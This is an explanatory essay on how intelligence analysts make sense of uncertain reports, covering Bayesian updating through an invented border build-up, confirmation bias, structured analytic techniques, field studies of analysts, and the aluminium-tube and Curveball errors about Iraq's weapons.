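# Sensemaking in intelligence analysis by people and machines

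## What intelligence analysts do and the terms needed to describe it

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning reports about foreign governments, armies and armed groups into judgments that officials can act on. The reports come from satellites, intercepted calls, diplomats, informants and the open press. They are incomplete, vary in reliability, and are occasionally planted by an adversary. Since the 1970s some intelligence officers and psychologists have argued that analysts make predictable errors when they reason from such material, and agencies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have taught their staff set procedures meant to prevent these errors. Researchers still disagree about whether those procedures work and how much of the job a computer can take over.

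Much of the work is secret, so outsiders know it mainly from people who have done it. The US National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) draws on committee members' experience, public meetings and published research. It describes analysts who are each responsible for an "account", a subject as broad as China's Communist Party or as narrow as the daily life of one terrorist leader. The analyst keeps a running list of questions about the account and searches the day's reports. She sets many of them aside, often on the strength of the title alone, so she can miss a relevant report if the sender has mislabelled it. She reads the rest and decides whether each item is new, whether it matters and whether it contradicts something else. Analysts repeat these steps many times, and skip some of them under time pressure.

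### An invented case

Suppose that Ostrel, an invented country, has moved two brigades to its border with Varda. An analyst in a third country covers Ostrel's army. At four in the afternoon, her foreign minister's office asks whether Ostrel will attack within the month. The minister will meet Varda's ambassador at nine the next morning.

She has four reports. A satellite image shows a field hospital near the border, with refrigerated trucks of the kind used to carry blood. In an intercepted phone call, an Ostrelian officer promises his wife that he will be home in ten days. An informant in Ostrel's defence ministry says the brigades have orders to attack. Some of his earlier reports were right and others were wrong. Ostrel's government has announced that the troops are on their annual exercise.

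She could receive any of these reports whether or not an attack is coming. Armies take blood supplies to exercises, officers mislead their wives, informants invent orders, and governments announce exercises before real wars. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer whose work shaped much of this field, wrote in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that even a large body of evidence that fits a hypothesis cannot prove it, because the same evidence may fit another hypothesis too.

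Her sources are also doubtful, which adds to the uncertainty of what she infers from them. If a report has a 75% chance of being true, and a true report would make some event 75% probable, then the chance that the report is true and the event happens is 56%. Heuer gives 56% as the probability of the event itself, which is right only if the event cannot happen when the report is false. According to Heuer, people seldom reason this way and tend to either accept a doubtful report completely or reject it completely.

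A question may also have no answer yet. The National Academies borrow a distinction from the intelligence scholars Gregory Treverton and Wilhelm Agrell between puzzles, which have a solution even if nobody on the analyst's side knows it, and mysteries, whose outcome depends on things that have not happened. The number of soldiers at the border is a puzzle. If Ostrel's president has not decided whether to attack, his decision is a mystery, and even the best analyst could only forecast it.

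So the minister should get a probability. It will be what Heuer calls a subjective probability, a statement of how strongly the analyst believes something, since nobody can rerun the month many times and count the attacks. Heuer wanted analysts to state it as a number, because words hide disagreement. He describes an analyst who had written that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week". The analyst and a colleague who had helped him prepare the article believed they agreed while they were writing it. But when an experimenter asked the analyst for a figure, he gave about 30%, and the colleague gave about 80%.

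### The terms, and Bayes' rule

Sensemaking is the process of finding an account that explains scattered information and revising it as new information arrives. The word comes from research on organisations, and the National Academies apply it to nearly everything an analyst does. A hypothesis is one possible answer to the analyst's question, compared with rival answers. The analyst in the invented case starts with two hypotheses, that Ostrel will attack or that it is holding an exercise.

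The base rate is how probable a hypothesis is before the analyst considers the evidence in the case. Her files show ten earlier build-ups of this size on this border, two of which ended in an attack, so she starts with a 20% probability of attack. A likelihood is how probable an item of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Statisticians use the word in this narrow sense, but in everyday English and in the American agencies' own rules it means the probability of an event. She judges that blood trucks would appear before 60% of attacks and at 20% of exercises. Given these two likelihoods, the trucks are three times as probable if the build-up precedes an attack as they are if it is an exercise.

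Diagnosticity is how well an item of evidence distinguishes one hypothesis from another. Heuer's example is a fever, which tells a doctor that the patient is ill but gives little help in choosing among illnesses. The government's announcement is similar, because Ostrel would announce an exercise whether it was holding one or hiding an attack. The announcement should therefore not change the analyst's judgment of which is more likely.

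Bayes' rule is the arithmetic that joins these quantities. In words: take the odds of a hypothesis against its rival before the evidence, multiply them by how many times likelier the evidence is under the hypothesis than under the rival, and the result is the odds after the evidence. With H for the hypothesis, R for the rival and E for the evidence:

P(H given E) / P(R given E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given R)]

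A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Seeing blood trucks multiplies these odds by 3, which gives 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such build-ups, 20 would end in an attack, and blood trucks would appear in 12 of those. The other 80 would be exercises, with trucks in 16. Of the 28 build-ups with trucks, 12 are attacks, or 43%. An attack is still less likely than not, even though the trucks are evidence for one, because only 20% of build-ups end in an attack.

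The analyst updates on the other reports in the same way. If she thinks the officer's phone call is two-thirds as likely under an attack as under an exercise, the odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%. If she thinks the informant's report is four times as likely under an attack, they rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. She can multiply the odds this way only if the reports are independent under each hypothesis. If the informant only saw the blood trucks and guessed at the orders, the analyst would be counting the trucks twice. Heuer warns that several related reports that agree may carry no more information than one.

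People use base rates badly even when given the numbers. Heuer reprints a problem about the Vietnam War in which a fighter fires on an American reconnaissance aircraft and the pilot identifies it as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time. Of the fighters in the area, 85% are Vietnamese and 15% Cambodian. The common answer is that there is an 80% probability that the fighter was Cambodian. Under Bayes' rule, the odds are 15 to 85 multiplied by 4 (the ratio of 80% to 20%), which is 12 to 17, or a probability of 41%. When experimenters reworded the problem to say that Vietnamese fighters did 85% of the harassing, most people took the figure into account and gave answers near 50%. People seem to use a base rate when it looks like a cause of the event.

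Real problems rarely come with a base rate, as Heuer concedes. The analyst's starting estimate of 20% depends on her choice to count build-ups "of this size on this border". If she had counted every exercise Ostrel ever held, she would have started much lower. She can use Bayes' rule to work out what follows from her guesses, but not to decide which count is right or whether 60% and 20% are good guesses about blood trucks.

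### Confirmation bias and its forms

Structured methods are mainly meant to reduce confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines this as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. The definition covers several habits that can occur separately, so failing to find one in an experiment does not rule out the others.

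One habit is ignoring alternatives. Heuer thought that most analysts work by "satisficing", a term from the economist Herbert Simon, which means they pick the first answer that looks good enough and check whether the evidence fits it. He based this on personal experience and conversations with analysts, not on measurement. In the invented case, the analyst left out the possibility that Ostrel is bluffing to frighten Varda into a concession, which made her evidence look more diagnostic than it was. A bluffing army would want satellites to see its blood trucks, so the trucks are as likely under a bluff as under an attack. If four of the eight earlier build-ups without an attack were bluffs, the image should have raised her estimate from 20% to only 27%, not 43%.

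Another habit is seeking only evidence that supports one's idea. The psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing sequences of their own and being told whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" would typically propose more ascending even numbers, which always fitted. The rule was any three ascending numbers, so an ascending sequence of odd numbers would also have fitted and exposed the mistake. By Heuer's account, only 6 of 29 people were right the first time they announced an answer, and none of 51 were in a later repetition. The experiment used a number puzzle and does not show that trained analysts do the same with reports.

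People also fail to adjust their beliefs when evidence is discredited. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and were told at random that they were doing well or badly. They went on believing in their skill or lack of it even after the experimenters revealed that the feedback had been meaningless. Heuer's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that people had already made up reasons for their success or failure and kept believing those reasons. In the invented case, suppose a colleague proves at midnight that the informant is a fabricator. The analyst's estimate should drop from 67% back to 33%. But she may already have worked out why Ostrel's president needs a war this spring, and that story will still seem plausible without the informant.

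### How structured techniques entered the agencies

A structured analytic technique (SAT) is a set procedure for writing out an analyst's reasoning so that others can challenge it. The best known is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates every item of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

Heuer's work on the psychology of judgment grew out of a dispute over a Soviet defector. According to the CIA's memorial article *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, he joined the agency in 1951 and spent 24 years in operations. During that time the agency split over whether Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, had really defected or been sent by the KGB. Heuer read a thousand-page case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, then read the opposing case and changed his mind. He concluded that both sides had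 argued like lawyers, picking the evidence that suited them. In 1975 he moved to the analytic side of the agency, where he wrote a series of articles on the psychology of judgment, which the CIA published as a book in 1999.

James Bruce, who taught a course on deception with Heuer in the 1980s, recalls an early success in which a graduate of the course used ACH to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into believing that an accidental fire had destroyed its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. This is one case, remembered by an admirer of the method, and it doesn't show how often ACH led analysts to wrong conclusions.

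For years, analysts could choose whether to use structured analytic techniques (SATs). According to the National Intelligence University, the US intelligence agencies' own college, Congress was prompted to act by the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) write in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the resulting law mandated the use of SATs.

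In the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, the U.S. Congress told the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, to ensure that they conduct "alternative analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate", and gave "red-team analysis" as the common name for it. Congress also required the director to appoint someone to check whether finished reports describe the reliability of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate information from assumptions and, "where appropriate", include alternative analyses. Another section gives analysts a person to turn to when they suspect bias or political pressure. The sections on analysis do not mention analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a matrix or structured techniques.

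The director's office put these duties into effect in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The agencies now work under a revised version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the director approved again in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community. Analysis must be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine standards of "tradecraft", or method. Several of the nine repeat items from the reviewer's checklist in the law. Analysts must also assess plausible alternative hypotheses, explain any change from earlier judgments, and make judgments as accurate as the information allows, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong.

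ODNI also fixed what the words of probability mean, which goes some way towards preventing misunderstandings like the one over the cease-fire:

| Terms an analyst may use | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
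| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are wide enough that the analyst in the invented case would tell her minister an attack is "unlikely" at either 27% or 43%. An analyst may also state her confidence, meaning how good the basis for the judgment is, but she must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

The directive gives analysts nearly as much freedom in how they reason as the law does. They must use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", but ODNI leaves the choice of technique to them and their agencies. An analyst could meet the standard on alternatives as well with a paragraph that seriously considers a rival explanation as with a matrix.

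The agencies mostly chose structured analytic techniques (SATs). Mandel and colleagues report that SATs became a staple of most analyst training programmes, that Britain and other Western countries made much the same reforms, and that the number of techniques has grown enormously since. They add that agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, believing that an imperfect technique must be better than none, and made little effort to test that belief.

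## Field studies of how analysts build hypotheses

Heuer described analysts' habits from experience. Since the late 1990s other researchers have interviewed analysts, recorded them thinking aloud and watched them work. They have published little, because agencies seldom let outsiders watch real cases. Most published studies cover fewer than twenty people.

### Interviews, thinking aloud and watching

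In a cognitive task analysis, an interviewer takes an expert back over a difficult case and works out from the answers what the expert had to know, notice and decide. Susan Hutchins, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card used this method with ten military analysts, averaging ten years' experience, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the study in detail.

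The first six interviewees were naval officers who had mostly answered short-lived questions, such as whether an enemy aircraft would approach the fleet in the next few hours. Several admitted to discounting reports of things they did not expect. Some also gave more weight to the kinds of data they understood, and knew this could lead them to a wrong conclusion. To study longer problems, the interviewers turned to four analysts who had each spent six weeks to three and a half years on one strategic question. Each drew a timeline of the case and came back for a second interview about it.

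One analyst had six weeks to report on whether President Estrada of the Philippines would fall and whether there would be a coup. He knew nothing about the country and started with travel books. Then he read embassy cables, telephoned experts and wrote files on about 125 people. He sorted these people repeatedly by whether they supported Estrada, by army unit, home region, family and school class, and by their part in earlier coup attempts, trying to guess which side each would take. He organised the material around five hypotheses and played "20 questions" on a whiteboard to work out what to ask next. About 80% of the information he needed was public.

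Interviews like this depend on memory. An analyst who describes a finished case may leave out the dead ends, and one who is asked "Did you formulate any hypotheses?" may call a hunch a hypothesis. In a think-aloud protocol, the analyst says what she is thinking while she works on a problem, and the researcher transcribes and classifies what she says. This records dead ends, though people cannot put everything they think into words and may work differently when they try. Other researchers watch analysts work and have to infer why they do what they do. The anthropologist Rob Johnston spent a year studying the CIA this way for *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Johnston, 2005).

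### Laser printers and the cost of sensemaking

Pirolli and Card's 2005 model of analysis grew out of a study of people who did not work in intelligence. In 1989 a team at Xerox began designing a general course on laser printers for the company's technicians. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993), which Pirolli and Card wrote with Russell and Stefik, reconstructed how the team did it.

The team had to make sense of 21 kinds of printer, each with between 300 and 6,000 pages of documents. It stored what it learned in a computer as linked records, each a form with blanks to fill in. The first version of the form had no separate places for a printer's components or the ways it could fail. The second had them but could not show that a part had parts of its own. The third could, but two people might enter the same part differently, one as a subsystem and the other as a component, so the team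 needed a fourth version to get a form that worked.

Russell and colleagues call each form a representation, and describe a loop. People look for a representation, put data into it, and find that some data do not fit and some blanks stay empty. They call these leftovers "residue". The residue pushes people to change the representation, and they go round again until it is good enough to use. The total cost is a sum:

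total cost = cost of finding a representation + cost of finding the data + cost of entering the data + cost of the final task

People change representations to reduce the total effort or to get better results for the same effort. At Xerox, extracting and entering the data took more than 75% of the project's time. This work allowed a program to group similar printer parts automatically, so the designers could compare two to three times as many properties as before. They estimated that they also tried about ten times as many orderings of the topics.

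The manual method produces more for the time spent on short jobs, and the computer method overtakes it only when the deadline is far enough away. The Ostrel analyst has 17 hours, so she would be foolish to spend them designing a database.

Russell and colleagues found the same loop in every other case they studied, including that of a business analyst who wrote a monthly newsletter on high technology. This is weaker evidence for the loop than it seems, because they had proposed the loop themselves and drew the diagrams of each case, and it is hard to say what they would have accepted as a counterexample.

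Pirolli and Card also borrowed mathematics from biology. An animal trying to get the most energy per hour has to decide which prey to chase and which to ignore, and an analyst with a pile of reports has to decide which ones to read. The resulting theory, called information foraging, treats a search as an attempt to gain as much information as possible per unit of time.

A made-up example illustrates the rule. Suppose an embassy cable is worth six points to an analyst, a press summary is worth two, and each takes ten minutes to read. If she needs 50 minutes to find a cable, she gains six points an hour from cables, or one every ten minutes. A press summary gives her two points in ten minutes, so she should read any she comes across. If a better search tool cuts the search for a cable to ten minutes, she gains six points from cables every twenty minutes, or three every ten, and she should stop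 reading press summaries, even if the tool also finds those faster. Russell and colleagues concluded more generally that readers should become pickier when good and bad material both arrive faster.

The scoring is the weak point. As they acknowledge, a document's value can change as the reader fills the gaps in her knowledge. The problem is worse for an intelligence analyst, because a dull press summary may contain the one fact that overturns her favoured hypothesis, and she cannot know this until she has read it.

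### From sources to a presentation

In Pirolli and Card's six-stage model, the analyst does more work and imposes more structure at each stage. The Ostrel case can go through all six.

She begins with the external sources, meaning everything she could search: the day's cables, imagery, intercepts and the press. She searches and filters them, and puts whatever might matter into a "shoebox". Hers holds thirty items, including her four reports on the build-up. She then reads the items and copies the useful pieces into an evidence file. The intercept may run to three pages, but she copies only one line, that an officer expects to be home in ten days.

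Then she arranges the pieces in a schema, a structure that shows how they relate. She might mark a calendar with the announced end of the exercise, the officer's ten days and the date when the trucks appeared. She uses the calendar to build a case for one or more hypotheses: that Ostrel is preparing to attack, is training, or is bluffing. Last, she turns the case into a presentation, here half a page for the minister.

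She can also go backwards through the stages. If the minister's office asks why anybody would take blood on an exercise, she has to re-examine her hypotheses. An attack would also need ammunition, so she checks the evidence file, then the shoebox, and finally runs a new search for ammunition trains. Pirolli and Card call movement from data to theory "bottom-up" and movement from theory to data "top-down", and Pirolli reports that analysts mix the two as opportunities arise. The stages form a foraging loop, in which analysts search, filter, read and extract, and a sensemaking loop, in which they develop a mental model that fits the evidence.

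The model was meant to show where technology could help. Rojo, in *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, summarises the places that Pirolli and Card listed. Four are in the foraging loop, where analysts have to divide their time between exploring (looking widely), enriching (narrowing the collection to better material) and exploiting (reading it closely):

- A tool could combine a rough view of a great many documents with a detailed view of a few, so that analysts can explore more in the same time.
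- Highlighted names and numbers, or automatic summaries, could shorten the scanning of each document.
- Analysts lose time when a new task or an odd report pulls their attention away, and a tool could reduce that loss.
- New hypotheses send analysts back to search again, so cheaper follow-up searches would help.

The other three are in the sensemaking loop:

- A large display could hold more evidence and hypotheses than an analyst can keep in mind.
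- A tool could help her to think of more hypotheses, so that she is less likely to force the data into the one she expected.
- It could also direct more of her attention to diagnostic evidence and to evidence against her hypotheses.

The last two are also aims of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Pirolli's group later turned into software. Designers of other analysis tools have also used the model widely, though Pirolli calls the diagram "notional" and says that it approximates what he and his colleagues saw across several analysts.

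### Frames

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people such as firefighters make decisions, proposed a different account with several colleagues in 2007. In *Klein et al*, Matuschak quotes their chapter's definition of sensemaking as "the deliberate effort to understand events". Their theory has two parts, data and frames. A frame is a story, map, script or plan. The data bring a frame to mind and help the analyst build it, and she then uses it to define, connect and filter the data. Deliberate sensemaking usually starts when a surprise makes someone doubt the frame she already has.

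Suppose that the Ostrel analyst has watched the annual exercise for years. As soon as she hears that two brigades have moved, she has a script in mind, in which the troops arrive, camp for a fortnight, fire at targets and go home. The government's announcement and the officer's promise to his wife both fit. She can now *elaborate* this frame by looking for details that should exist if the script is right, such as a timetable for the return trains.

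The blood trucks don't fit the script for an exercise, so she may *question* the frame by asking whether trucks appeared last year or whether someone misread the image. If she decides that the army is rehearsing its medical supply and the trucks are empty, she *preserves* the frame. Or she can *compare* frames by setting the script for an attack beside the script for an exercise. The trucks are central to an attack, and the phone call would then be either a lie or a sign that the officer expects a short war. When the informant reports orders to attack, she may *replace* the exercise with the attack. She will then reconsider things she ignored last week, such as a new telephone line to the border. She had left it out of her shoebox because armies lay telephone lines all the time, but now she treats it as evidence.

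The two accounts differ most clearly on the telephone line. In Pirolli and Card's model, an item can enter the evidence file before the analyst has any view of what it means, and hypotheses come near the end, though she can go back. Klein and colleagues argue that something becomes data only when an analyst has a frame in which it matters. They would therefore expect her to have a hypothesis from the start and to miss whatever it makes uninteresting. Faster searches or a bigger display would not have helped her find the telephone line.

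Klein's surprises are much like the residue in the printer study, since both are data that do not fit and force a change. But the Xerox team changed its form because the old one made the work slower or the results worse, while the Ostrel analyst changes her frame because she has begun to think it is false.

Heuer wanted analysts to hold several hypotheses open, whereas Klein and colleagues think that experts commit early and then revise. According to Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, a post on a forum about expertise, Klein and colleagues said that a single expert who "keeps an open mind" in a natural setting would refute their theory. The post also suggests checking that any such person really is among the best. That condition makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the open-minded expert was not expert enough. Even if experts do commit early, novices and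 experts who face something new might still do better by following Heuer.

### What observers saw

Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, came closest to watching professionals work on a realistic problem. They asked ten analysts to explain why the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 and what the consequences were. The analysts, who were not rocket experts, had a database of about 2,000 reports, mostly from the press, and far too little time to read them all. The researchers recorded every search, opened document and remark.

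An analyst with 18 years' experience, researching the Ariane 5 explosion, searched for the year, the space agency and "satellite", and got 250 documents. He added the word "lost" and got 42, then "rocket" and got 29. He opened one about an earlier accident, glanced at another from 1997, and carefully read a newspaper story from the day after the explosion, then said he had enough. In his briefing he blamed a fault in the steering. The underlying cause was a software error, in code that the designers had reused from the Ariane 4 and that the new rocket did not need after lift-off. He was aware of the risk he was taking, since he rated his confidence at three out of five and said that he would want a second, independent source.

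The others searched in much the same way, adding keywords to their first query until the list was short enough. Nobody found all nine documents that the researchers judged most useful. Dhami and Careless (2021), in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide*, note that these analysts opened between 4 and 29 documents and relied heavily on no more than four. Patterson and colleagues traced the false statements in the briefings to three sources. Some analysts made assumptions that would normally be right but were wrong for this accident. Some repeated errors from documents they had read, and others relied on reports that later reports had overturned, for instance on the date of the next launch.

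Either theory can account for this, because a forager stops when more reading no longer seems worth the time, and someone with a frame stops when the story is complete. Dhami and Careless summarise two other studies that fit Klein's account better. Stoney Trent and colleagues watched four groups of ten military analysts in a training exercise and found that they tended to fixate on one view of the problem. George Chin and colleagues gave five analysts two invented scenarios, and the analysts assumed information was valid until something proved otherwise.

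Patterson and colleagues watched individuals for a single session, whereas Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, followed three teams for ten weeks. The teams were made up of 14 students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania, most of whom already had job offers. Each team answered a real question from a client, such as which behaviour might identify employees who threaten a defence department. The researchers could read each team's shared website and its edit history, interviewed the teams twice, and sat in on about three hours of meetings.

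The students collected information, analysed it and wrote all at once for nearly the whole project, though Kang and Stasko had expected them to do these in sequence. A team would start searching before it knew what to research and start writing before it had enough information. One team changed its map of the problem drastically halfway through, and one added a new source ten days before the deadline. Kang and Stasko concluded that deciding how to frame the question mattered more than analysing any given set of data, and they cited Klein's theory in support.

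Kang and Stasko also argued that Pirolli and Card's model describes well how information changes from raw reports into a finished product, but not how people work. Analysts jump between nonadjacent stages, and on a single day may have a polished report on one subtopic and a heap of unread documents on another. This criticism is partly about how other people have read the diagram, since Pirolli's own description includes "lots of back loops", and Kang and Stasko acknowledge that he and Card offered the model as a starting point. But a tool designer who builds a separate program for each stage will make work harder for people who work in all the stages at once, and the students did complain that none of their programs connected to the others.

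The students did not have to deal with security clearances and faced very little bureaucracy. Their instructor thought they worked much as professionals do, but he may not have been an impartial judge.

In a questionnaire, Dhami and Careless gave 144 British analysts a short scenario and six activities to put in order: understand the request, plan, obtain data, process the data, interpret the results, and report. Only 16% gave this logical order. Many put planning late or left it out, or put interpretation before processing. Analysts with more training or experience did no better. Dhami and Careless argue that skipping stages wastes effort, can leave the customer's question unanswered, and makes the work hard for others to check.

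The 16% figure needs careful interpretation. Random ordering of the six activities would be correct only once in 720 tries, and swapping a single pair counted as failure. The analysts were also saying what they would do in an invented case, not being observed at work. In a second questionnaire, 113 analysts rated how often they used various strategies. They reported using deliberate strategies more often than intuitive ones when working out what the customer wanted, processing data and reporting, but not when planning, obtaining data or interpreting results, though people may well overstate how deliberate they are.

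Kang and Stasko saw good students work out of order, and experienced analysts in Dhami and Careless's study described doing the same. The researchers disagree over whether this is bad, perhaps partly because the tasks differed in size. Dhami and Careless accept that analysts may have to loop back on complex problems, and a ten-week project is more complex than a six-line list. But looping back after learning something is different from never having planned, and neither pair of researchers compared the accuracy of people who did and did not keep to the order.

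### Right answers and causes of error

Most of these researchers had no way of knowing whether the analysts were right. The instructor in Kang and Stasko's study placed all three teams in the top 10% of projects over eight years, but he was judging the quality of their work, not whether their conclusions were correct. One team had forecast the future of online education 5, 10 and 20 years ahead, which nobody could check in 2011. The interviewers recorded how the coup analyst sorted his 125 people, but did not compare his conclusion with what happened in Manila, where Estrada lost power in January 2001 after the army abandoned him. Even one such comparison would be weak evidence of how well an analyst had worked, because luck also affects whether a conclusion turns out to be right.

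An observer who doesn't have the right answer can easily mistake good judgment for bias. After the Ostrel analyst saw the blood trucks, an exercise was still the more likely explanation, at 57% by Bayes' rule. But her continued belief in it would have looked to an observer like a textbook case of confirmation bias, because she would have acted the same way if she had ignored the trucks.

Patterson and colleagues knew the right answer because they chose an accident that investigators had already explained. This let them count the analysts' false statements, which they did to find the sources of error, not to grade the analysts. The four analysts who found some of the best documents and relied on them made fewer false statements than the other four, but they also took more time and read more documents. Reading more may have prevented mistakes, or careful people may have read more and would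 have made fewer mistakes anyway. With eight analysts, the difference could also have been luck. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some analysts to read more and compare how many mistakes each group made.

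## Case studies of intelligence failures

Official inquiries can compare analysts' conclusions with the truth, which most of these researchers could not do. The best-documented failure concerns Iraq. In October 2002 the US agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint report, that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological weapons, no substantial stock of chemical weapons and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991.

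President Bush appointed a commission to explain the intelligence agencies' error about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, draws on the agencies' files and interviews with hundreds of officials. It is detailed enough for readers to follow two of the mistakes step by step.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. There were two hypotheses about what they were for. They could be rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for a bomb. Or they could be bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had copied from an Italian one, the Medusa. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed in centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear specialists,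 believed in rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The commission's account of the evidence can be set out like this:

| Evidence | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alloy | Its strength suggested a nuclear use | Iraq had declared the same alloy in its Nasser 81 rockets in 1996, and 14 other countries had used it in rockets |
| Dimensions | Close to two old centrifuge designs | Identical to the Nasser 81, including the thickness of the walls |
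| Manufacturing tolerances | Too strict and expensive for rockets | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed, and inexperienced engineers who copy a weapon often ask for too much precision |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which suggested a high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the strict tolerances |
| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story | What Iraq would say if it were true |

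The Energy Department also examined how well centrifuges made from the tubes would work. A test at one of its laboratories showed that they could enrich uranium, but badly. Iraq's own design from before the 1991 war had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the less capable centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country with a secret bomb programme had ever run.

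The CIA was more confident because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialized in conventional weapons, thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The Energy Department had published them in an August 2001 report that both analysts said they never received. In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Medusa, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Those specifications were probably the most diagnostic information it could have requested, and they were easy to obtain.

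All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA told policymakers so. Many analysts took this as support for the nuclear hypothesis, but it showed only that the tubes were consistent with that hypothesis, and they fit the competing one better.

In the estimate, the agencies that intercept communications and study satellite images sided with the CIA. The Energy Department rejected the argument based on the tubes but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, the reassembly of its nuclear scientists, and reports, later found to rest on forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Readers therefore saw that "most agencies" agreed, though their reasons were incompatible. Only the State Department's bureau dissented.

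After the war, the Iraq Survey Group judged that the tubes were for rockets. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications, hoping to make the rockets more accurate. But Iraq had also accepted lower-quality home-made tubes for the same rockets, which didn't fit this explanation. An analyst who rejected every hypothesis with some evidence against it would have rejected the right one.

### Curveball

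The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories came mostly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. It passed his claims to the DIA's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to judge whether he was truthful. Analysts could check whether his story was plausible, but not whether he had been where he said he was.

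Three other people seemed to support him, with one report each. One took back his story in October 2003. Another came through an Iraqi exile group. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, and analysts were using the report again by July. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended both meetings to prepare Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, but did not realise that the speech used this man's information. The third described laboratories on trucks and railway cars. In the estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources".

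Analysts received several warnings about Curveball himself:

- In May 2000 an American who met him noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the foreign service had said that he spoke none.
- In 2001 satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.
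- In April 2002 a second foreign service found parts of his behaviour typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.
- That autumn a representative of the service that handled him told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator and had had a nervous breakdown.

On 19 December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on the Iraqi informant known as Curveball. She said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. An analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate and that another source supported them, and the analyst's view prevailed. Officials disagree about how much the head of the CIA and his deputy heard about the dispute, but nobody told Powell. The operations officer's division chief had at first thought her warning unimportant because he assumed that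 the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball's office had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme had started there. He had also been abroad when the fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed supposedly happened. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

Circular reporting occurs when one report reaches analysts by several routes and looks like several reports. In the invented case, the Ostrel analyst thought an attack 33% likely before she heard from the informant, whose report was four times as likely if an attack was coming as if it was not. Suppose two friendly services then send similar reports from sources they will not name. If all three sources are independent, she should multiply the odds by 4 three times, which raises them from 1:2 to 32:1, a probability of 97%. If the informant talked to all three services,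 she should multiply only once and stay at 67%.

The WMD Commission warned that intelligence services had shared reports without saying where they came from, which helps to explain why so many of them agreed about Iraq. Conclusions about one kind of weapon also supported conclusions about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's reports on biological weapons reversed this, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other.

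### Explaining away the evidence

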